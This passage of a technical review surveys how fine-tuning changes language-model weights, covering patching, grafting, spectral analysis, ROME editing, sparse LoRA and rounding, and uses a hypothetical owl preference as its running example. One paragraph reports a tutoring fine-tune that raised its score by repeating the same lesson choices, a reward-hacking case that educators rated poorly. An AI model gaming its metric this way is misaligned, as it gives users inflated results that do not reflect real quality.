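The sum is over the layer's matrices, and ‖…‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This method needs the least computation, but it cannot distinguish a change that affects answers about owls from one that affects nothing.

Singular value decomposition writes the update to a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

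ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming vector points along a direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by a strength σᵢ, and writes it along another direction uᵢ. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The rank-one owl update described earlier has a single piece, where v detects the question and u is the owl column. The squared strengths add up to the squared size of ΔW, so each piece's share of that total is its squared strength divided by the sum.

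### Patching human preferences into Llama

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) used activation patching to look for human preferences in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with 16 layers. The tuned model was Meta's instruct version. The test data were 80 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which human raters had chosen one answer and rejected the other. Patching a single layer's activations from the tuned model into the original raised the margin in favour of the chosen answers, most strongly around layer 8. Chaudhury concluded that alignment depends on a narrow band of middle layers.

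Two further analyses seemed to support this. One was a LASSO regression, which finds the coefficients w that minimise

‖Y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

where Y holds the patching effect for each pair of answers, X holds the distance between the two models' activations at each layer, and the second term pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient. In the other analysis, Chaudhury reduced the tuned activations at layer 9 to their four strongest directions and patched in this simplified version. Its average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations.

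However, the only nonzero coefficient, for layer 8, is −0.18, so the patching effect was smaller on pairs where the two models differed more at that layer. One would expect the opposite if that difference carried the preference. LASSO also tends to keep one of several closely related inputs and drop the others. Each layer adds to the residual stream it receives, so the distances at neighbouring layers probably rise and fall together. The zeros for layers 7 and 9 therefore don't show that those layers matter less.

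The low-rank result is hard to interpret because Chaudhury gives two figures for the share of the variance in the activations that the four directions hold, about 15% in the text and 98.6% in the table. The result is striking if 15% is right, because a small part of the activations then produces nearly all of their effect. If the share is 98.6%, the simplified activations are almost a copy of the full ones and should have almost the same effect. Either way, the directions describe the tuned model's activations as a whole rather than what fine-tuning changed in them.

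The weak effect in the late layers is also puzzling. After the last layer, only a rescaling and the final matrix remain. Replacing the whole residual stream there, at every position, should make the original model answer almost exactly as the tuned one does, so the effect should equal the full difference between the two models. If that effect is small, tuning hardly changed the margin on these pairs, and the patches in the middle layers changed it more than tuning did. Answer length may be one cause of this larger change. The margin compares the log-probabilities of entire answers, so a patch that made all text less likely would raise the margin whenever the rejected answer was longer.

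Another limitation is that Chaudhury tested only one pair of models, an original and its instruct version. The two differ in everything Meta's fine-tuning taught, including how to answer a question, so the experiment is weak evidence that preferences in particular sit in the middle layers. Chaudhury describes that training as SFT in the text but as DPO in a figure.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) has firmer evidence that a learned change can occupy few directions, although it concerns accuracy on a task and not preferences. The researchers found the directions along which the tuned and original activations at layer 18 differed most, and patched only those:

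h(patched) = h(original) + VVᵀ( h(tuned) − h(original) )

where V holds the chosen directions. Sixteen directions were enough to reach about 91% to 94% of the tuned model's performance. The share of the improvement they recovered is somewhat lower, since the original model already had an accuracy of 36.3%. Patching the activation difference raised this to 73.0%, while patching another set of directions, picked for their geometric structure, raised it only to 37.3%.

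### When late layers depend on early ones

Patching the residual stream leaves out whatever the later layers learned, because the original model's weights finish the computation. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured how much this matters by cutting each model in two at about 60% of its depth and recombining the parts. For each combination, Zhou calculated

Y(early, late) = logit(tuned model's token) − logit(original model's token)

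at the first position where the two models' top answers differ. Swapping in the tuned late layers then has two possible effects, depending on which model's early layers come before them:

Δ(original) = Y(original, tuned) − Y(original, original)

Δ(tuned) = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, original)

Across five pairs of original and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, the tuned late layers added an average of 0.76 logits when they followed the original early layers and 2.44 when they followed the tuned ones. More than two-thirds of the 2.44 logits therefore depended on the tuned early layers. These averages are for points where the two models in a pair disagreed. At disagreements picked at random from later in the answers, the gap between the two effects was 56% as large.

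OpenMath2, a maths fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, behaved differently. On maths prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits when run after the original model's early layers and 3.28 after its own. A large change in the late layers can evidently take effect without changes to the earlier ones.

Zhou fine-tuned models with LoRA to give answers in one of four formats, such as plain text or JSON. Half the models learned to respond to an ordinary instruction and half to a meaningless code such as "::DAX::". The answers were identical. In the models trained with codes, the late layers depended more on the tuned early layers, by an average of 5.56 logits for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. This dependence was greater with codes in all six pairs of training runs, though the size of the difference varied about threefold on each model.

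The original model can already process the question "What is your favourite animal?" If Zhou's result extends to preferences, fine-tuning could produce the answer "owl" mainly by changing the late layers, but a preference that appears only after a secret code word would require changes to the early layers too.

### Grafting weights onto the original model

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, let γ vary with the position in the text, so their grafted model can use the tuned weights for one word and the original weights for the next. They fine-tuned four small models, with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights each, on about 10,000 short texts about invented films. They gave the models the start of a sentence, such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and counted the completion as correct if the right name was among the five most likely next tokens.

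The first actor's name and the last token before the answer accounted for nearly all of the learned facts. Using the tuned weights only at these two positions gave nearly the same accuracy as the fully tuned model. Using them everywhere else instead left accuracy close to zero, about the same as in the original model.

Nief and colleagues call the two routes enrichment and recall. In enrichment, the tuned weights add information about the co-star to the residual stream while the model processes the actor's name, and the original weights can carry it to the answer. In recall, the original weights process the name, and the tuned weights retrieve the co-star at the last position. For some models and sentences, one route alone was enough. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

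Activation patching does not easily separate these routes. Replacing the residual stream at the last position also overwrites whatever attention has already copied there from the actor's name, so the patch mixes facts retrieved at the last position with facts copied from earlier ones.

The researchers then looked for the components responsible for recall. A model trained on "A starred with B" generally fails to learn "B starred with A". They used this limitation to train one model on both orders and another that learned the same kind of sentence but saw each pair of names in only one order. They then grafted weights from the first model onto the second to separate the weights that store the fact from those used for the general task. In Gemma and Llama, most of the fact came from two parts of the last quarter of the layers: the feed-forward blocks and the matrix that turns each attention block's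 result into a vector for the residual stream. The rest of the attention weights mattered mainly for the task.

The results held up less well on real text. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, along with paraphrases, the two positions together still nearly matched the tuned model, but each by itself was weaker.

A preference could use similar routes, but which one it uses may depend on the form of the question. "What is your favourite animal?" doesn't mention owls, so there is no owl token to enrich. The tuned weights could retrieve "owl" at the last position, or add information earlier, at the words "favourite animal". A choice between an owl and an octopus names both animals, so the tuned weights could add a signal of approval at the owl tokens. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices by adding such a signal by hand. Stated and revealed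 preferences might therefore rely on different weight changes, even after the same training. Grafting the tuned weights at the owl tokens alone, and then at the last token alone, would test this.

Since either route can be enough to produce the preference, a researcher also has to graft everything except the suspected positions. If the model still states the preference, there is another route.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared grafting with activation patching on instruction following. They worked with single attention heads, which are the parallel units that make up an attention block, and single neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Their score for grafting the weights of a component c is

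E(c) = [ F(original with tuned c) − F(original) ] / [ F(tuned) − F(original) ]

where F is how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer points in a direction that represents an instruction. For activation patching, they used the same formula but copied the component's activation instead of its weights. There are too many neurons to graft one by one, so they estimated each neuron's effect by multiplying its weight changes by the gradient of F.

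The grafting score mainly identified components in the early layers. The activation patching score also identified attention heads in the middle layers, which collected and combined the early layers' outputs.

The method favours early sources to some extent, because a component after the chosen layer cannot affect F and so could never be identified as a source. Grafting one component at a time also misses changes that work only in combination, which Zhou's results suggest are common after instruction tuning.

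### Splitting a preference update into directions

In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the weight updates produced by DPO and by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, into pieces of different strengths. They used LoRA with a rank of 64, so the update to each matrix had at most 64 pieces. In 12 combinations of model, training method and data, a few pieces became much stronger than the rest, but a long tail of weaker ones remained. In one run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strength of the strongest piece grew from about 0.0014 to 0.017.

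To summarise how concentrated an update is, they used its effective rank:

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

A matrix made of two equally strong pieces has an effective rank of 2. If their strengths are 3 and 1, the effective rank is 1.75, even though the stronger piece accounts for 90% of the squared size. In the Qwen run, the median effective rank across matrices was 43.6 early in training, fell to 41.5 and ended at 42.0. By this measure, the update stayed spread over many directions and hardly became more concentrated.

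The researchers then tested what the strong and weak pieces do. They trained two DPO adapters on puzzles with checkable answers, one on tasks with short, direct solutions and the other mostly on tasks that need several steps. They split each matrix's update into its 16 strongest pieces, called the head, and the rest, called the tail, and added each part to the original model. The table shows accuracy on tasks like those in training and on trick tasks that expose shortcuts.

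| Version | Direct run, familiar tasks | Direct run, trick tasks | Multi-step run, familiar tasks | Multi-step run, trick tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.1% | 32.9% | 16.1% | 32.9% |
| Full update | 22.6% | 50.6% | 21.0% | 46.0% |
| Head only | 0.7% | 21.2% | 2.6% | 45.4% |
| Tail only | 15.7% | 31.9% | 15.9% | 29.9% |

The tail alone did almost nothing, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head carries the dominant behavioural effect. But the head alone didn't reproduce the tuned model. It nearly destroyed performance on familiar tasks, which the full update had improved. In both runs, the tuned model's scores were closer to the original model's than to the head-only model's. Averaged over all six tests, they differed from the original model's by 10 percentage points in the direct run and 11 in the multi-step run, and from the head-only model's by 20 and 12 points.

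The tail therefore matters a great deal once the head is present. This is possible because the network is not linear, so the effects of two parts of an update needn't add up. The tail also has to come from the same run as the head. When the researchers combined the head from one run with the tail from the other, the result differed from the head alone by only about 3 points on average, but from the fully tuned model that the head came from by 11 points in one case and 18 in the other.

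A final experiment restricted the update during training. With only the 16 strongest directions kept after every step, accuracy on familiar tasks rose from 13.9% to 16.3% in one run and 19.8% in the other, compared with 27.8% and 32.5% for unrestricted training. Keeping only the weaker directions left the average scores unchanged. Any direction that began to grow would soon have joined the top 16, and the procedure would have deleted it, so the experiment cannot show whether the model could have learned the task through weak directions if they had been allowed to grow.

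These runs concern ways of solving puzzles, and a preference for owls may need fewer directions. Still, deleting the weaker directions from an owl-preference weight update to make it easier to study could produce a model that behaves like neither the original nor the fine-tuned one.

### Where the update is largest

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the update to each layer's attention matrices. In OLMo2-13B, it was about 0.05 in the early layers and rose after the midpoint to more than 0.10 in the last layer. They suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and fades as it travels back through the network. A fading signal can't be the whole explanation if the developer uses Adam, the usual training algorithm, because Adam adjusts each weight's step to offset the recent size of its gradient.

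Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the original and tuned models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, replacing the first or last fifth of OLMo2-13B's layers lowered accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, while replacing middle layers could raise it by 0.3. Differences this small could easily be noise. Their stronger evidence for the middle layers comes from training only some of the layers, which doesn't show where ordinary training makes its changes.

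*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, which trained 1,070 models from 12 base models and ten datasets. Updates were again larger in layers closer to the output, but the correlation between the size of a layer's update and the improvement in the model's overall accuracy was strongest about 60% of the way through the layers. The largest changes are therefore not the best guide to how much a model has gained, though this doesn't prove that the middle layers cause the improvement.

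Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, found most of the change beyond all the layers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with LoRA on 589 examples to raise its score on a measure of how well a tutor adapts to a student. The measure scored each of a lesson plan's five activities separately, so a plan could get the highest score by repeating the same choices five times. The tuned model did this in every case and its score rose, but educators rated its plans 3.03 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.46 for the original plans from Google's Gemini.

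The final matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, held between 75% and 93% of the squared size of the update. Per weight, the change there was 18 to 30 times larger than in any of the 64 layers, which all changed by similar amounts. The model had largely memorised its training text. Of the 750 descriptions it wrote for the cases that educators rated, 748 were exact copies from a bank of 100 phrases.

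The table compares these results with those from patching and grafting.

| Source | Measure | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Size of the update to the attention matrices | Last layers |
| Harada and colleagues | Correlation between update size and accuracy gain | About 60% of the depth |
| Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz | Share of the squared size of the whole update | Final matrix |
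| Chaudhury | Effect of patching the residual stream | Around layer 8 of 16 |
| Sun and colleagues | Effect of grafting one component's weights | Early layers |
| Nief and colleagues | Effect of grafting weights at the last token | Last quarter of the layers |

Some of the disagreement comes from which weights each study included. Zhao and colleagues measured only attention matrices, and the LoRA adapters that Zhang and colleagues decomposed didn't modify the final matrix, so neither study could have found a change there.

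Within a single model, a smaller weight change can also have a larger effect. Suppose fine-tuning makes an early layer write 0.1 more along a direction of approval whenever the text mentions owls, and later layers amplify this tenfold, adding 1 to the owl logit. Suppose a late layer also writes 0.5 directly along the owl column, which adds only 0.5. The late layer would stand out if we measured the updates, but grafting each change separately would show that the early one raises the logit more. Patching the residual stream halfway between the two layers would also recover the early layer's contribution, as in the earlier example of layers 5 and 20.

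A similar difference could explain the correlation that Harada and colleagues found. If every fine-tuned model has to change its last layers a lot to produce answers in the right format, the size of that change will be only weakly related to how much each model improved. Changes to the middle layers may depend more on what each model learned.

The training data also matters. In the tutoring study, adapters trained on more varied answers had a smaller share of their update in the final matrix, 66% to 80% for three and 41% for the fourth. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of this variation may be chance. But the pattern makes sense, because changing the final matrix can easily make a fixed phrase more likely, while choosing between many answers based on the student's situation requires more computation before that matrix.

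A one-word answer such as "owl" is closer to the fixed phrases. If the final matrix is trainable, fine-tuning could make its owl column respond more strongly to the residual stream after a question about favourite animals. If the developer freezes that matrix, as in the adapters that Zhang and colleagues studied, the preference has to come from changes in earlier layers.

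## Does it matter which weights are changed?

If freezing one matrix only makes fine-tuning store a preference elsewhere, where researchers find it may depend on how the developer trained the model. Researchers first encountered this problem when they tried to find where a model stores a fact, then changed the weights there to see whether the answer changed.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The researchers run the model normally and record every activation. They run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes it lose the answer. Then they repeat the noisy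 run, but restore one recorded activation at one position and layer:

indirect effect = p(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − p(Seattle, with noise)

This is activation patching between two runs of the same model. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies them to the position where the model answers.

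They then tried to rewrite facts in those blocks with a method called rank-one model editing, or ROME. It treats the second matrix of a feed-forward block, W, as a memory that turns an incoming vector k into an output Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method first records the vector k* that reaches W at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random openings. It then searches for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. Finally, it changes W so that k* produces v*:

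W(new) = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the vectors that W usually receives and limits how much the update disturbs other memories. Multiplying W(new) by k* gives exactly v*. The update has rank one, like the earlier owl update.

On 7,500 invented facts, the edited model ranked the new answer above the old one every time for the original wording and 96.4% of the time for paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, it still ranked the correct answer higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did worse on both, scoring 87.9% for paraphrases and 40.4% for similar subjects. The edits generalised best in the middle layers, roughly the layers tracing had identified, which seemed to confirm the location.

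If facts are stored where tracing finds them, an edit should work better at a layer with a larger tracing effect for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion weights, and editing each fact at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

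These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase at every layer except the last. The failures at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%, and tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left far more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

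### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Causal tracing measures where activations carry a fact while the unedited model runs. Editing weights elsewhere can still change the answer, because the residual stream is a running sum to which each layer adds its output. Suppose layers 10 to 14 together add 3 to the logit for "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 20 add 8 to the logit for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although layers 10 to 14 still add as much to "Seattle" as before.

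The editing result does not contradict the tracing result. Hase and colleagues suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any of the middle feed-forward blocks could hold any fact equally well. Tracing was also useful for choosing the token position, since edits work best at the last token of the subject's name. But we can't infer that a layer is the best one to edit because a fact passes through it, or infer from a successful edit where the model had stored the fact.

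An edit has a definite location. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of a ROME update can reveal which layer was edited. But that layer may have contributed little to the original answer.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem with a behaviour, truthfulness. They studied Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false, and made the model more truthful by steering them. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that steering the chosen heads worked far better than steering 16 random ones.

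The advantage of the chosen heads disappeared when the researchers improved the edits. They trained a steering vector for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers and a loss similar to that of DPO, instead of deriving the vector from average activations. With trained edits, 16 random heads were often as good as the 16 chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning all the heads. The researchers then trained edits to 24 single heads picked at random. Five of these edits matched fine-tuning all the heads, and none of those five heads had stood out in the probes.

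The other 19 heads did less well, so location still made some difference. But at least five separate places each work alone, so a successful edit at one of them can't show that truthfulness is stored there. Likewise, in the steering experiments with Gemma, adding the preference vector at layer 23 changed the model's choices, but a vector trained for another layer might have worked just as well.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling certain attention heads can remove a particular capability. This is a different test from adding a behaviour, because a model may need a few specific heads for a task it already performs even if a developer could teach it something new by changing weights in many places. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that the importance of which weights are changed depends on the task. In published work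 on editing and unlearning facts, changing located weights worked clearly better than changing random ones, but the paper's own experiments found no such advantage for other kinds of task. It attributes the difference to feed-forward blocks, which dominate factual tasks and whose role shifts less during training.

There is little evidence of this kind for values or preferences. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research concerns facts, because a fact has a clear subject and a clear target answer. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements, but it used a default layer and did no tracing. Even a successful edit at that layer would not show where the model's own moral judgements come from.

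### Training a small set of entries

Fine-tuning can adjust many weights at once, so the choice of weights may matter less than it does for a single edit. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) tested this in *Not How Many, But Which* by fixing the number of trained weights and varying which ones were trained. They used LoRA, in which the update to each weight matrix is the product BA. They froze A at its random starting values and trained only k entries of the B matrices, leaving the others at zero.

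In one condition they picked the k entries at random. In the other, they first ran about 50 examples through the model, computed the gradient for every entry of B, and kept the entries with the highest scores. One of their two scores is

score = | (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N |

where gₙ is the entry's gradient on example n, the direction and rate at which changing that entry would change the loss. An entry scores highly if the examples agree on which way it should move. The other score averages the squared gradients, so it also favours entries with large gradients that change sign. Scoring took less than ten seconds.

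The table shows accuracy with the first score. The trained entries made up less than 1% of B. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and MATH-500 is a harder set.

| Model, training and test | Before training | Random entries | Chosen entries | Ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT, seven general tests | 53.0% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT, seven general tests | 70.9% | 71.1% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
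| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning, GSM8K | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning, GSM8K | 62.1% | 62.3% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning, GSM8K | 79.3% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, reinforcement learning, MATH-500 | 43.6% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 50.8% |

Under SFT, random entries came within about a point of carefully chosen ones, partly because there was little to gain. On the four larger models in this comparison, ordinary LoRA improved accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, and random entries achieved between a fifth and two-fifths of that improvement. The 1.5B model is a better test. Random entries achieved most of a 9.4-point gain on it, although a separate comparison in the same paper puts their accuracy at only 55% to 56%. On a test of maths problems with images, random entries gained 3.9 points and ordinary LoRA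 gained 4.4. So random placement works under SFT, but the evidence that it works nearly as well as careful placement is mixed.

Under reinforcement learning, random entries failed on all three Qwen base models, which had not been fine-tuned as assistants. Varying the number of entries from 1,000 to 10,000 didn't help, and neither did making the update 128 times larger. Some of the jump from 9.8% to 64.2% may come from learning to present answers in the expected form, since the paper also gives 44.5% as the untrained 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K. The 3B model shows the same contrast from a consistent baseline.

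Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to which weights were changed. On MATH-500, changing random entries gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct nearly all of the gain from ordinary LoRA, though on GSM8K it made the model slightly worse.

### How steps add up or cancel

Sehanobish and Lovering explain the contrast by comparing the gradients of successive training steps. A hundred steps of 0.01 move a weight by 1 if they all go in the same direction, but typically leave it only about 0.1 from where it started if each goes up or down at random.

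On GSM8K, the gradients of different SFT steps on Qwen2.5-1.5B had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.08 under reinforcement learning, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When the researchers added the steps together, 93% of the SFT signal remained by their measure, compared with 34% for reinforcement learning. On the harder maths problems, the similarities were 0.76 and 0.04. SFT keeps training the model towards the same kind of answer, so almost any set of weights is pushed in a steady direction. In reinforcement learning, the direction depends on which of the model's own attempts happened to be rewarded, and most weights move back and forth. Only a small minority are pushed consistently, and a random selection will mostly miss them.

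The explanation fits the 1.5B model well but doesn't cover every case. On GSM8K, the reinforcement learning gradients of Qwen2.5-7B had a similarity of 0.41, and 78% of the signal survived, compared with 73% for SFT on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Yet changing random entries improved the 7B base model by only 0.3 points. How unevenly the gradient is spread must matter too. The top 0.05% of entries held about 8% to 15% of the squared gradient, so a random set of the same size receives a far weaker signal at each step. These measurements also come from the start of training, and the alignment may change later.

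### Whether a preference has one address

Which individual entries score highest depends on LoRA's random initialization. A different random matrix A gives matrix B different inputs, so the same entry of B has a different effect. When Sehanobish and Lovering added noise as large as A itself, only 42% to 54% of the 10,000 highest-scoring entries stayed the same.

Those entries were almost always in the same parts of the model. Across eight random versions of A, the first five layers of Qwen2.5-7B always held about 99% of the chosen entries. Over half were in the matrices that compute what attention copies from each position, and most of the rest were in the matrices that write attention's output to the residual stream. The locations were similarly stable in Llama-3.2-3B, but there 92% of the entries were in the second matrix of the feed-forward blocks.

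A claim that a preference is stored in certain weights could therefore be true of one trained model and false of another that states the same preference. The claim can still be informative about a finished model. When Sehanobish and Lovering deleted entries from trained LoRA updates in order of their score, accuracy fell by up to 12.2 points more than when they deleted the same number at random, so accuracy depended more on some entries in those updates than on others. But the researchers say the set their method selects isn't necessarily the only one that would work, and two runs with different starting values could rely on largely different entries.

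These experiments all measured skills, such as solving maths problems and following instructions, not preferences. To test the owl preference, one could fine-tune the same model twice with SFT, training a different random set of B entries each time, with no overlap between the two sets. If both versions favoured owls across a varied set of questions, neither set could be the only place the preference can be stored. If neither version did, but training a set chosen by gradient worked, the choice of weights would matter more for preferences than it seems to for most skills taught by SFT.

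### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further in reducing what training can adjust. Their method changes each matrix W by

W(new) = W + UΣ( v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from the strongest pieces of W itself, each P is a small random matrix that stays fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v. Several matrices share the same v, so the total for the whole model can be as low as one.

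Training 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and SFT reached 84%. Another table in the paper has the same model starting at 88.2% and reaching 91.8%, so the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Across six maths tests, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%. This is about two-thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights, though the baseline and the result of full training come from another research group.

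Training only thirteen numbers still changes many weights, because each number scales a fixed pattern that spreads over whole matrices, and together they alter every matrix to which the method applies. The experiment shows how few numbers training needs to adjust, but not whether the change sits in a small part of the model. Random patterns succeeded here under reinforcement learning, but random entries of B failed. This may be because the patterns recombine directions that each matrix already uses strongly, while a random entry affects one arbitrary coordinate. Another difference, which Sehanobish and Lovering point out, is that Morris and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models.

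Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs more trainable parameters than reinforcement learning because it trains the model to reproduce every detail of the example answers, including details irrelevant to the task. When the reward is either given or withheld, reinforcement learning supplies at most one bit of useful information per attempt. By this reasoning, SFT on one-word answers such as "owl" might also need very few parameters, because there is little detail to reproduce, but Morris and colleagues didn't test anything so simple.

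### Changes that rounding removes

Rounding can also erase a small weight change when the model is saved. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next value above 1 is about 1.0078, so a weight changed from 1 to 1.003 rounds back to 1.

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured how much of a small update this removes. They used LoRA to make NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, a model with 120 billion weights, a better coding agent, and released it in two number formats. They measured the change in the stored weights as

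relative change = ‖W(new) − W‖ / ‖W‖

taken over the matrices they had adapted. It came to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the BF16 version and 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the version that mostly uses 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, or about 3 parts in 100,000.

In the BF16 version, the typical change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring values that the format can store. Rounding erases changes smaller than half the gap, so only 2.6% of the weights moved. It removed 66% of the update's size, and what remained had a cosine similarity of 0.26 with the update that LoRA had learned. In the lower-precision version, rounding would have removed 93% of the same update, and all of it in the parts stored in 4 bits. Whether a change survives depends on its size relative to the gap at that weight, which is wider for larger weights, and not on how much the change affects the model's behaviour.

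Sandha and colleagues therefore rounded the weights at every training step and computed the loss on the rounded model. This let training adjust to the part of the update that remained after rounding, though it didn't preserve more of the update. For comparison, they trained an ordinary LoRA update on the same data and rounded it only at the end. The two stored models were equally far from the original. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, the model trained with rounding scored 69.1% and the one rounded at the end scored 63.5%. The original scored 60.7% according to NVIDIA and 63.3% in the researchers' own tests.

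The comparison somewhat favours their method because they chose which training step to release partly by its results on some of the same Terminal-Bench tasks, and their training also imitated other rounding that happens while the model runs. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software. The model trained with rounding scored 72.3%, the ordinary LoRA model 70.5% and the original 71.1%. Rounding after training also did not erase every effect of the ordinary LoRA training. On a selection of the command-line tasks, the original model repeated a step that had already failed in 45% of its attempts, compared with 38% for the ordinary LoRA model and 37% for the model trained with rounding.

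The number format also affected which weights changed. In the BF16 version, 43% of the squared change was in shared experts, which are feed-forward blocks that process every token. In the lower-precision version, these blocks use 4-bit numbers, which an update this small can't change, so the researchers froze them and trained other matrices instead. Both versions improved about equally at predicting the example actions in data they hadn't yet trained on, even though the shared experts in the lower-precision version didn't change. But that version gained only 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench over NVIDIA's figure for the original, compared with 8.4 for BF16.

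A weak preference for owls could disappear in the same way. A developer might see it clearly while the LoRA update is separate, then add the update to the stored weights and publish a model that no longer has it. Anyone looking for the preference should therefore test and compare the weights that users run.

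## Why does a small weight change alter answers to unrelated questions?

A language model uses the same weights for every question. A training step that makes "owl" a more likely answer to "What is your favourite animal?" therefore changes weights that also help produce the model's answers about capital cities and tax law. Ren and Sutherland derived a formula for how much a training step on one prompt changes the model's answer to another.

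### One training step, two prompts

Call the prompt used for training u and the prompt whose answer we observe o, and suppose that each answer is a single token. In plain gradient descent, the training step is

θ(new) = θ − η ∇L(u)

where θ stands for all the weights, ∇L(u) is the gradient of the loss on u, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The loss depends on the weights only through the logits on u, so its gradient splits into two factors:

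∇L(u) = J(u)ᵀ G(u)

J(u) is a table with a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every trained weight. Each entry is how fast that token's logit on u changes as that weight increases. G(u) lists how fast the loss changes as each logit increases. For SFT, G(u) equals the model's current probabilities minus the target probabilities, which are 1 for the trained answer and 0 for everything else.

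The corresponding table for the other prompt, J(o), turns the weight change into a change in logits there:

Δz(o) ≈ J(o) (θ(new) − θ) = −η J(o) J(u)ᵀ G(u)

The product J(o) J(u)ᵀ is K(o,u). It remains to convert logits into log-probabilities. An answer becomes likelier only if its logit rises by more than the average, so we subtract the average change in the logits, counting each token in proportion to its current probability. The matrix A(o) performs this subtraction, which gives the result:

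Δ log p(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o,u) G(u)

G(u) measures how wrong the model still is on the training prompt. Once the model answers "owl" 99% of the time, no entry of G exceeds 0.01 in size, and further training steps on that prompt barely change the model's answers to any prompt. A(o) depends only on the model's current answers to the second prompt.

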